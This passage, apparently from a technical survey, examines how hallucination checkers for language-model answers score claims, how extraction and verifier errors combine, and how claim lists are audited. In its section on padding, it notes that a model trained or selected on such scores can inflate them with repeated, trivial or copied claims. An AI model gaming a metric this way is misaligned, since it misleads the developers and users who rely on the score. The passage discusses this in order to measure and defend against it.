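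A relevant sentence is easy to miss in a long document, so HallDetect divides the source at five scales, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. This produces at most 31 overlapping chunks. The classifier compares each claim *c* with every chunk *k*, and the claim's score is the best evidence for it minus the best evidence against it:

score(*c*) = maxₖ *P*(entailment | *k*, *c*) − maxₖ *P*(contradiction | *k*, *c*)

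The two maxima can come from different chunks. In the paper's worked example, the source is an article about a city's plan to extend a light-rail line, and the probabilities are illustrative.

| Claim | Best entailment | Best contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the line. | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
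| The new stations will have underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

For an answer with *n* claims, the final score is

1 − (score(*c*₁) × … × score(*c*ₙ))^(1/*n*),

which is 1 minus the geometric mean. Higher means more likely to be hallucinated, and HallDetect flags an answer at 0.5 or above. If any claim scores 0 or less, the final score is automatically 1.

Under this cutoff, HallDetect penalizes a claim the source never mentions whenever the classifier finds even slightly more contradiction than support, even if it finds little of either. For example, the article never mentions parking, but the claim about it would be enough to flag the answer. The rule is broader than the paper's description of it as a way for one confident contradiction to flag the whole answer.

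The cutoff also means that a small difference in one claim's score can change the result. If nine claims score 0.89 and a tenth scores 0.01, the final score is 0.43 and the answer passes. If the tenth scores −0.01, the final score is 1. A claim could easily score this close to 0 when retrieved documents disagree. If the source contains both the old and the current leaflet, the claim about four tablets would have strong support in one chunk and a strong contradiction in another, so its score could fall just above or just below 0.

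The paper tests HallDetect on four benchmarks and compares it with, among others, the same classifier reading the whole source and the whole answer at once. These are the results with Mistral-7B as the extractor:

| Benchmark | HallDetect precision | HallDetect recall | HallDetect F1 | Whole-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (QAGS-CNN/DM) | 0.627 | 0.970 | 0.762 | 0.638 |
| Dialogue summaries (TofuEval) | 0.224 | 0.944 | 0.362 | 0.286 |
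| Deliberately altered summaries (FalseSum) | 0.623 | 0.864 | 0.724 | 0.465 |
| Biomedical answers (PubMedQA) | 0.305 | 0.893 | 0.455 | 0.429 |

HallDetect caught most of the faulty answers, but on the dialogue summaries more than three quarters of its flags were false alarms. On the news summaries, the whole-answer check had a precision of 0.833 but a recall of only 0.517. Some of HallDetect's gain in F1 may come simply from flagging more answers. If half the answers in a test set are faulty, a checker that flags every answer gets an F1 of 0.67.

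With the other two extractors, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the F1 on news summaries stayed between 0.734 and 0.771, which the paper cites as evidence of stability. On the biomedical answers, however, F1 ranged from 0.455 with Mistral to 0.672 with Llama, presumably because the extracted claims differed. A much simpler method, which compares the overall meaning of the source and the answer, scored 0.603 on the biomedical answers.

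The comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from splitting the answer, because HallDetect also splits the source and uses a different scoring rule. The paper tests only one threshold, reports single runs, and leaves out the most similar trained fact-checkers, such as MiniCheck. It also identifies a cause of false alarms, which is that a chunk can contain a pronoun without the name it refers to, and the classifier may take this for a contradiction. The limit of ten claims is another weakness for long answers, since most of the facts in a 35-fact biography would go unchecked.

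### Auditing answers and ranking systems

A pharmacist who reviews answers before patients see them needs to find every dangerous sentence, but averaging can obscure a wrong dose among many correct claims. One contradicted claim lowers the score of a four-claim answer by 0.25 and that of a twenty-claim answer by only 0.05. A logical AND or a minimum is a better fit because one failed claim fails the whole answer. Claims the sources don't mention should also fail, because an invented children's dose could do as much harm as a wrong adult one. These rules cause more false alarms, especially in long answers, so it is sensible to send answers that fail to a person, along with the claims that failed.

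Meshkov argues that strictness should vary by field, using a medical assistant and a technical support bot as examples. The medical answer lists three correct symptoms of a heart attack but recommends an ordinary doctor's appointment when the source calls for immediate hospitalization. Its verdicts average 0.75, but he estimates that an expert would give it 0.3 to 0.5. The support bot gives two correct tips for a router problem and adds that checking the account balance may help, which the source doesn't mention. Its verdicts average 0.67, and he estimates that an expert would give it 0.8 to 0.9.

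The two cases also involve different kinds of error, since the medical answer contradicts its source while the router answer makes a claim that its source doesn't mention. A rule that scores a contradiction as −1 and an unmentioned claim as 0.5 would give the medical answer 0.50 and the router answer 0.83. Both scores fall within Meshkov's estimated ranges, and the rule would be equally strict in both fields. It would still be too lenient for the pharmacist, because an invented dose would earn half a point.

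A comparison of systems should use both the average share of claims that pass and the share of answers with no failed claims. Suppose every answer contains 20 claims, and system A makes one error in each answer while system B makes ten. Every answer from both systems fails under a logical AND, but the averages, 0.95 for A and 0.50 for B, show that A is better. Now suppose system C gets nine out of ten answers entirely right and half the claims wrong in the tenth. Its average is also 0.95, but 90% of its answers are free of errors, compared with none of A's.

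Averages can also pick up small differences. In *WinSyn*'s tests of two question-answering systems on workplace email, one scored 0.016 to 0.019 higher on faithfulness in all four datasets. With 22 to 28 questions per dataset, a gap this small could be due to chance, and it doesn't show whether either system's remaining errors were serious.

### Repeated and trivial claims

Padding an answer can inflate an average score. If the tablet answer restated the correct dose six more times, and the extractor listed each repetition, the share of supported claims would rise from 2/4 to 8/10, even though the answer would still advise taking four tablets. Under DeepEval's default, six vague remarks that the leaflet neither confirms nor contradicts would raise the score from 0.75 to 0.90. With *WinSyn*'s prompt, which has the verifier accept common knowledge, obvious statements would also raise the score.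 A logical AND avoids this problem because extra correct claims can't cancel a failed one.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how far such padding can raise FActScore, the share of an answer's facts that a knowledge source supports. They trained two models, one of them the small and already outdated GPT-2, to write biographies full of repeated easy facts or trivial statements, such as that the person exists. They then scored the biographies with and without CORE, their method for filtering claims before verification.

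| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 gained less from repetition, probably because a model has to produce a correct fact before repeating it can help. In another test, Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into ordinary biographies and then added padding. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones, but they never did when CORE was used.

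CORE first weights each claim by how informative it is. The user, or a language model, supplies statements that would be true of almost any subject, such as "this person breathes". A classifier estimates the probability *P* of the claim given each statement, and the weight is the lowest value of −log *P*. A claim that follows from one of these statements has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0, and CORE drops it.

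Next, CORE selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, provided that no selected claim implies another. This removes paraphrases, which imply each other, and weaker versions of the same fact. For example, "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", so only one of the two can stay, and the weights favor the more specific claim. The original text must also imply at least a chosen share of the selected claims, because extractors sometimes distort the text when they split it.

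Removing a weaker claim shouldn't hide an error. If the source doesn't support "Collins was a pilot", it can't support a more specific version of that claim either, so the verifier should still reject the specific one. This depends on the classifier correctly judging which claims imply others, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of CORE's results is limited by its classifiers. The filter can also lower the scores of ordinary text. On medical questions, the score for Mistral's normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%.

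Inflation matters most when developers use the score to train or select models, since this rewards models for anything that raises the score. When the check is for faithfulness, a model can also pad its answer with irrelevant sentences copied from the source, which count as supported. These may be specific and different from one another, so CORE's basic filter would keep them. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional relevance check that sets the weight of off-topic claims to zero, and a developer who scores answers against long documents would probably need it.

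## What probability says about errors passed from step to step

All of these scoring rules start from the verdicts, and a mistake at any earlier step can make a verdict wrong. Simple probability shows how these mistakes combine. Rates given without a named study are illustrative.

Consider a pipeline that extracts facts from the source as well as claims from the answer. To catch the advice to take "up to four a day", it has to get three things right. The extractor must list that claim, it must also list the leaflet's limit of three tablets, and the verifier must recognize the conflict. Suppose the extractor lists 95% of the answer's claims and 90% of the source facts that matter, and the verifier is right about 90% of contradictions when it has both sides. The chance of catching a contradiction is then

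0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77.

The pipeline misses 23% of contradictions, although no step fails more than 10% of the time. If a contradiction depends on two source facts, the chance of catching it falls from 77% to 69%.

A verifier that reads the leaflet directly skips the middle step, which would raise the chance to 0.86 if its accuracy stayed the same. But it may be less accurate with a long source. At these rates, extracting source facts helps only if the verifier would otherwise recognize fewer than 81% of contradictions (0.90 × 0.90).

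The multiplication is exact if a team measures each rate on cases where the earlier steps succeeded. A team can do this by comparing the extracted lists with the texts by hand, and it can isolate the verifier's contribution by replacing its verdicts with human labels. Multiplying rates from separate tests assumes that the errors are *independent*, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another.

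### One dropped source fact

A missing source fact can hide a contradiction or cause a false alarm. The effect on the score depends on whether the rule passes unmentioned claims (contradiction-only) or fails them (strict). The table gives the tablet answer's score under each rule, assuming the verifier makes no mistakes with the facts it has.

| Source facts on the list | Contradiction-only score | Strict score | Claims the strict rule flags |
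|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.75 | 0.50 | Daily maximum, food |
| Daily maximum missing | 1.00 | 0.50 | Daily maximum, food |
| Interval missing | 0.75 | 0.25 | Interval, daily maximum, food |

Under the contradiction-only rule, losing the source fact "at most three in 24 hours" gives the answer a perfect score, because no remaining source fact contradicts the claim about four tablets. If the verifier is accurate, dropping source facts can never lower this score, and an empty list would give every answer 1.00.

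The strict rule still flags the dangerous claim, though the stated reason, that the leaflet doesn't mention a daily maximum, would be false. Suppose the verifier labels 90% of claims as unmentioned when their source fact is missing, and wrongly flags 3% of supported claims when the fact is present. The strict rule then catches 86% of contradictions instead of 77%, but it also flags about 12% of supported claims (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.03).

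DeepEval's FAQ attributes low faithfulness scores to the model that wrote the answer. If a developer has chosen to penalize claims that the source facts don't mention, the cause may instead be a gap in those facts. The FAQ also suggests the cap on source facts as one remedy when a true claim fails. Lowering the cap removes more facts, so it could make the problem worse when that penalty is on.

### False alarms in long answers

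*Verify with Caution* (2025), which examines automatic support checkers, judges whole answers by a logical AND, so one false alarm is enough to fail a good answer. If the checker flags each supported claim with probability *f*, independently of the others, it passes all *n* claims of a fully supported answer with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate for the whole answer is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

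If the checker wrongly flags 3% of supported claims (*f* = 3%), the chance that it wrongly flags at least one claim in a fully supported answer is 11% for four claims, 46% for 20 and 66% for 35. At the strict rule's *f* of 12%, that chance would be about 92% for 20 claims. To keep it at 5% for 20 claims, the checker could wrongly flag only about one supported claim in 400.

False alarms can also make a checker look better at finding faulty answers than it is. Suppose an answer has 19 supported claims and one contradicted claim, which the checker catches with probability 0.77. The checker would flag 87 of every 100 such answers, but in 10 of those 87 it would flag only correct claims. A pharmacist who reviewed only the flagged claims would miss the error in those 10.

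### Errors with a common cause

Errors are rarely independent. A confusing passage can cause the verifier to misjudge several claims at once. False alarms then cluster in fewer answers, so the 46% estimate is too high. Suppose the false-alarm rate per claim is 21% for the hardest 10% of sources and 1% for the rest. The average is still 3%, but only about 26% of fully supported 20-claim answers contain a false alarm.

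The three-step estimate tends to be too low when steps fail for the same reason. If one awkward sentence causes both the extractor and the verifier to fail, the pipeline misses one contradiction, rather than the two it would miss if they failed on different sentences. With success rates of 95%, 90% and 90%, the pipeline would catch 90% of contradictions if the failures overlapped as much as possible and 75% if they never overlapped.

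A second verifier helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two verifiers that each miss 20% of unsupported claims will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if their errors always coincide. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, found evidence of such overlap when they used GPT-4.1-mini to check claims from answers about heart disease against passages from European guidelines. They audited all 606 claims that it flagged as contradicted and found that 235 were consistent with the guidelines. GPT-5.4, given the same prompt and passages, also flagged 113 of those 235, or 48%. It flagged only 11 in a sample of 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted. The two models come from the same developer, and the passages may have contributed to errors by both.

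Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such overlap among models that chose the better of two answers. They estimate how many independent judges a group of *n* is worth from the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five small open models, each used with two prompts, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but on one set of examples their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three carried about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. The formula behind these equivalents measures statistical information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

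Asking the same model again may help even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings on one benchmark were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

The benefit of choosing models from different companies is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same company, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models. DeepEval uses one model for both the claims and the verdicts by default, which makes shared misreadings more likely.

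### Correcting the supported share

The verifier's mistakes also distort the average share of supported claims. Let *s* be the true share, *f* the false-alarm rate per claim and *r* the detection rate, or recall. The checker passes the supported claims it doesn't flag and the unsupported claims it misses, so the observed share is

*o* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*).

With *s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.03 and *r* = 0.80, *o* = 0.9215 + 0.0100 = 0.9315. This score is nearly two points too low, because the checker wrongly flags more supported claims than it misses unsupported ones. For a worse system with *s* = 0.70, the score would be 0.739, which is too high. The observed gap between the two systems is therefore about 19 points, although the true gap is 25.

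If *r* is greater than *f*, solving the equation for *s* recovers the true share:

*s* = (*o* + *r* − 1) / (*r* − *f*) = 0.7315 / 0.77 = 0.95.

This correction dates from 1978, when it was used to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

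To estimate *f* and *r*, people have to label claims that the checker has also judged. The supported claims give *f* and the unsupported ones give *r*. Labelling only the flagged claims isn't enough, since it doesn't reveal how many unsupported claims passed. A random sample also contains few unsupported claims when the answers are good, about 50 in 1,000 here. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share as

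[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₀ + *s*² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of claims the checker scores, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled unsupported and supported claims. If *n* is very large and a random sample of 1,000 labelled claims contains 50 unsupported ones, the margin of error is about ±1.5 points at 95% confidence.

Those 1,000 human labels would give the share of supported claims directly, with a margin of ±1.4 points, so the correction doesn't help in this case. Lee and colleagues found similarly that on one benchmark, none of seven model judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. The correction is more useful when a team can estimate *f* and *r* once and reuse them for many batches of answers. It still works if the share of supported claims changes between batches, as long as the checker's error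 rates stay the same.

That condition can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same model judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's *r* − *f* was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Using the judge's error rates on one model for both can reverse the comparison, so that the better model appears worse. A small *r* − *f* also magnifies any mistake in *o*: an error of one percentage point becomes 1.3 points when the team divides by 0.77, but 5.6 points when it divides by 0.18.

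The margins above also hold only if the labelled claims are independent. Claims from one answer share a source and whatever makes it difficult, so an analyst should use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related test questions. If 1,000 claims come from 50 answers and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2, they give about as much precision as 208 independent claims.

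The cardiology audit shows that a nearly correct average can hide many missed errors. Masimov and colleagues confirmed 284 of the 606 flagged claims as real errors. From a physician's review of 100 accepted claims, they estimated that 3.2% of all 14,274 accepted claims, or 452, were wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 95.1% of claims were correct, close to the 95.9% that the verifier accepted, because the false alarms offset most of the misses. Yet the verifier detected only about 39% of errors (284 of 736), although the uncertainty in the physician's sample means the rate could be anywhere from 23% to 75%. These figures are only a rough guide to faithfulness because the physician judged whether claims were clinically correct, and 37 of the supposed false alarms concerned claims that matched another edition of the guidelines but not the one supplied.

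### Removing claims below a calibrated threshold

Correcting an average doesn't change the answers that users see. *Conformal calibration* uses labelled answers to set a threshold for removing doubtful claims, so that a chosen share of the filtered answers contain no unsupported claim. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe the procedure:

1. Split *n* labelled answers into claims and give each claim a score for how likely it is to be supported.
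2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold above which every remaining claim is supported.
3. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of faulty answers.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims whose scores reach that threshold.

With 30 labelled answers and a 90% target, the formula selects the 28th threshold. If the new answer comes from the same process as the labelled ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall at any of 31 positions in the order, so it falls at or below the 28th with probability 28/31, or 90.3%. This argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the labelled and new answers wouldn't change their joint probabilities. It doesn't require claims to fail independently, because the calibration treats each answer as a whole. The scores don't have to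 be accurate either, but poor scores make the filter remove more correct claims.

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested the method on systems that search up to three times, using earlier results to write the next query. They took 60 questions from each of three collections and repeatedly split each set into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96% to 97%, mostly by deleting text, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show.

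| Questions | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90% | 51.8% | 27.9% | 83.8% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

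An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the stricter target made the remaining non-empty answers slightly less reliable.

The small calibration sets probably explain part of the loss. With 30 labelled answers, a 95% target requires using the highest of the 30 thresholds, so one difficult answer determines how much the filter removes from all the others. The scores may also contribute, since they measure how similar a claim is to the retrieved text. "Up to four tablets a day" is about as similar to the leaflet as "at most three", so a threshold that removes the wrong limit would probably remove many correct claims too.

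The guarantee applies to answers on average. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, warn that reliability can vary by topic, so a filter could meet its overall target but fail more often on questions about children's doses. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, calibrate a separate threshold for each group of questions. Their filter ranks claims by their estimated probability of being true and adds them as long as the product of the probabilities stays above the threshold. If the claims are independent, that product is the probability that they are all true. The guarantee holds even if they aren't, because the threshold is set using labelled answers.

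The labels also have to be correct. Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write the answers and label the claims, so their results measure support as that model judged it. Exchangeability can also fail, for example when a developer replaces the model that writes the answers. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated filters on claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims sometimes fell below the target, most noticeably in mathematics.

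The filter only chooses among the claims the extractor listed, so no threshold can restore a claim the extractor missed. If the extractor misses "up to four a day", that claim gets no score, and a system that deletes rejected claims from the original answer would leave it in the answer unchecked. A system that writes a new answer from the accepted claims would drop it, but would also drop a correct limit of three if the extractor had missed that instead. A language model could try to fill such gaps, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that using a model to repair filtered text brings back the risk of invented claims.

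## Audits of extracted claims

An accurate verifier is of little use if the extractor has missed claims or changed the answer's meaning. Several research teams have therefore audited the extracted claims by comparing them with the text they came from before looking at any verdicts.

In 2024, Wanner and colleagues gave an early reason to audit extracted claims. They split the same model-written biographies with several extractors and found that a model's FActScore changed with the extractor. For example, an extractor that listed the tablet's strength separately from the number of tablets would split the tablet answer into five claims instead of four. Three of the five would be supported, so the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.60.

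### What auditors measure

Most audits check three properties, although the names for them vary.

| Property | Requirement | Failure in the tablet example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the text | The answer implies the claim | "Adults can take three tablets a day" | Faithfulness, entailment |
| Coverage | The list includes everything the answer claims | No claim about the daily maximum | Recall, comprehensiveness |
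| Standing alone | A reader can understand the claim without the answer | "They work best with food" | Decontextualization, completeness |

"Faithfulness" here means how well a claim matches the answer, not how well the answer matches its source. In the table's first failure, the extractor corrected the answer's mistake, so the claim agrees with the leaflet but not with the answer. In the second, the verifier never checks the mistake. In the third, the verifier has to guess what "they" refers to.

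Coverage is the hardest of the three to measure. An auditor can check whether the answer implies a claim by reading the claim alongside the answer. To find missing claims, the auditor needs a second list of claims to compare with the extracted one, and two careful auditors can write different lists.

Wanner and colleagues proposed DecompScore, a measure that avoids this problem. It counts the claims that the original sentence implies and averages the count per passage. A higher score is meant to show that the extractor captured more of the text without inventing anything. They also designed an extraction prompt based on Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements consist of simple facts, and on a linguistic theory that describes an event through many small statements about it. This prompt scored higher than the earlier methods they tested.

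However, DecompScore doesn't account for missing claims, and needless splitting raises the score. A list with the four tablet claims scores 4. A list that left out the daily maximum but added "The tablets are for adults", "The tablets contain 500 mg" and "Adults can take tablets" would score 6, even though it omits the answer's dangerous error.

### Four types of extraction error

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examines texts that a verifier judged correctly as a whole but incorrectly after an extractor had split them into claims. It identifies four types of error in the claim lists: omitted context, ambiguity, over-splitting and altered meaning. (RefChecker's lead author is a different Hu.)

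*Omitted context* includes missing details and missing links between facts. In one example, the text states that French authorities cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticized President Macron's comments on Islam. The extractor listed the cancellations and deportations but not the reason. If a source confirmed both numbers but gave a different reason, the verifier would accept both claims and miss the error.

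A lost condition can be just as serious. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), which checks AI answers to veterinary questions, includes the list of claims extracted from a sentence about dogs with sepsis. The sentence recommends continuous or prolonged infusion of certain antibiotics when separate doses can't easily keep the drug at the target level. One extracted claim is "Continuous infusion of beta-lactam antibiotics is recommended for dogs with sepsis," and the condition is in a separate claim further down the list. A verifier that saw only the first claim might reject it because the source recommends infusion only in some cases, even though the answer stated the condition correctly.

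*Ambiguity* means that a claim contains a pronoun such as "his" or "they", a vague reference or an incomplete name. An extractor produced "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" from a sentence about Robert Koch's discovery of the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. A verifier checking this claim against a history of medicine could match it to the wrong bacterium.

*Over-splitting* produces claims that are repetitive, trivial or too small to keep their meaning. One extractor split the statement that North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean into three claims, one for each continent, so each claim reads as if a single continent surrounds the ocean. In another case, the extracted claims included "I am an AI language model", which came from a disclaimer at the start of an answer about a Russian fighter jet.

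*Altered meaning* covers claims that add to the text or contradict it. A false statement that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund was extracted as four claims that they did not. All four are true, so a verifier would accept them and the false statement would pass. RefChecker's extraction prompt is meant to prevent this kind of correction.

Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4o label the errors made with two extraction prompts. FActScore's prompt, which asks for atomic facts, caused far more over-splitting. The prompt from VeriScore, a later method that extracts only verifiable claims, more often omitted context. Splitting a text that was already a single concise claim also tended to make it ambiguous. When a model used descriptions of the errors to revise the lists of claims, final accuracy improved, which suggests the categories capture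 faults that affect accuracy. But the team chose its original examples because splitting had led to a wrong result, so those examples can't show how common such faults are in ordinary use.

### Claimify and ambiguous sentences

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, presented a set of automated audits and an extractor called Claimify. They tested Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and compared it with earlier extractors.

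A language model judged whether each claim followed from the sentence it came from and the surrounding text. To measure coverage, a model first broke each sentence into small elements and labeled each as verifiable or not. This method penalizes an extractor for leaving out verifiable elements and for including unverifiable ones, such as opinions.

The test of whether a claim stands alone is the most useful for judging the consequences of an error. A model rewrites the claim with as much relevant context as possible, and the researchers search the web for evidence on both versions. If both get the same verdict, the missing context probably did no harm, but if the verdict changes, the extractor left out something important. A developer could run the same test on a fixed set of source documents.

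About 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the original text. Claimify also had the best balance between including verifiable content and excluding unverifiable content, and it was the least likely to omit context that would change a verdict.

Claimify also handles ambiguous sentences differently from most extractors. For example, the instruction "Older adults and children with kidney disease should take half a tablet" doesn't make clear whether the older adults must also have kidney disease. Claimify checks the surrounding text for an answer. If readers would still be unlikely to agree on one interpretation, it extracts no claim from the sentence.

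Skipping an ambiguous sentence prevents the verifier from judging a meaning the writer may not have intended. In a medical answer, however, the skipped sentence could contain a dangerous instruction, and a score based only on extracted claims would not reflect it. A tool that skips ambiguous sentences should therefore show them to a person, who can ask for a clearer answer or check both interpretations.

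### Hand audits from 2026

Three studies published in 2026 had people inspect claim lists, and all three found relatively few errors.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of extracted claims to test methods of estimating a model's confidence. Two of its authors checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers, which were biographies or collections of facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Only one claim misstated its answer. Another 13 were correct but needed context to be understood, and the lists omitted three claims.

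Kartáč and colleagues examined the lists of claims extracted from 120 randomly selected segments of veterinary answers, most about a sentence long. They found problems in 11 of the lists, or 9%. Five slightly changed the meaning, three didn't split the text fully, two contained unresolved references and one contained uninformative claims. None had invented or missing claims. With a sample of this size, the true share of faulty lists could plausibly be from 5% to 16%.

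*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written conclusions with those of expert reviews of medical evidence. Two doctors checked 469 claims extracted from 200 sentences, including sentences from both the AI and the expert conclusions. They judged 96.4% of the claims faithful to the text and 96.0% complete. The claims fully covered 98.0% of the sentences, and 90.5% of the sentences had no redundant claims. Models had rewritten incomplete claims and removed irrelevant or repeated ones before the doctors saw them, so the results describe the whole extraction process rather than a single prompt.

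| Study | Text | Sample | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and colleagues | Biographies, science and geography | 410 claims from 15 answers | 409 implied by the answer, 397 stand alone, 3 missing |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Veterinary answers | 120 segments | 11 segments with faulty lists |
| Jung and colleagues | Conclusions about health evidence | 469 claims from 200 sentences | 96.4% faithful, 96.0% complete, 98.0% of sentences covered |

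The veterinary audit's error rate seems higher than the one Bouchard and colleagues found because it counted segments rather than claims. The full veterinary dataset has about four claims per segment, so 120 segments contain roughly 500 claims. If each faulty list has one or two bad claims, about 2% to 4% of the claims are bad, which is similar to the 3.4% (14 of 410) that Bouchard and colleagues found.

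As with false alarms, even a low rate of incomplete claims matters in a long answer. If 4% of claims are incomplete and the errors are independent, a list of 20 claims has a 56% chance of containing at least one incomplete claim.

The type of error matters too, especially in medical text. A systematic review may conclude that a treatment *might* help a little and that the evidence is very uncertain. An extractor that reduces this to "The treatment helps" drops both the hedge and the size of the effect. Jung and colleagues measure how many of the expert review's claims an AI conclusion supports. If one of those claims has lost its hedge, an overconfident AI conclusion could look correct. Their four overall rates don't separate lost hedges from other faults, so a team that checks medical answers should count lost hedges on their own.

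### Larger losses with weaker extractors

The hand audits mostly tested capable models with prompts that their developers had chosen for the task. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared several extractors on peer reviews of machine-learning papers and found much larger differences. The paper's system checks whether the manuscript supports a reviewer's claims, so it first has to split reviews that mix facts with opinions and recommendations.

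Each extractor's claims were compared with a reference list. Precision is the share of extracted claims that match a reference claim, and recall is the share of reference claims that the extractor found. GPT-5-mini determined whether two claims matched.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenice | 0.872 | 0.538 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.889 | 0.587 | 0.707 |
| Gemma | 0.868 | 0.762 | 0.811 |
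| o4-mini | 0.990 | 0.817 | 0.895 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.994 | 0.849 | 0.915 |

The three weaker extractors erred mainly by missing claims. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, missed 41% of the reference claims, compared with 18% for o4-mini. These figures may include some facts that the extractors did find. If an extractor puts two facts in one claim, that claim may match only one of the two reference claims, and the other counts as missed.

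The difference in precision is smaller in percentage points but still important. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues describe Qwen3-4B as close to the best models on this measure, yet 11% of its claims matched no reference claim, compared with 1% for o4-mini. Precision also doesn't penalize repetition, because several copies of a correct claim can all match the same reference claim. This may have raised the precision of Gemma, which produced 2,464 claims to Qwen3-4B's 923.

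The paper's appendix names two different models as the writer of the reference list, o4-mini in one part and GPT-5-mini in another. Whichever wrote it has an unfair advantage, so these two models' scores are less reliable than their large lead over the others suggests. A person checked 150 of the matching decisions and agreed with 134 (89%). With that much disagreement, the small differences in precision among the three weaker extractors are little evidence that any of them is more precise than the others.

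The team also had o4-mini score the weaker extractors' claims without using the reference list. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-4B's claims scored 0.45 for making exactly one assertion each and 0.52 for being understandable on their own. Gemma's scored 0.38 and 0.33. These claims were much worse by both measures than the claims in the hand audits.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues still chose Qwen3-4B to build their collection of test claims. They reasoned that a missed claim only makes the collection smaller, whereas a badly written one makes a verification result unreliable. They also wanted a model that others could run. The choice is sensible for a test set, because the researchers can collect more reviews, but it would be a poor one for checking the tablet answer, where the missed claim might be the one about the daily maximum.

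### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from the kind of text. Most sentences in a biography or a list of facts about a mountain have the same subject, and their facts are easy to separate. Peer reviews refer to "the method" or "Figure 1", and their judgments often depend on several experiments. An extractor that works well on biographies or lists of facts can do badly on peer reviews. Kartáč and colleagues cite *MedScore* (2025), which found that FActScore's extraction method produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims from medical answers. VeriScore and CORE, the filter described earlier, often left claims out.

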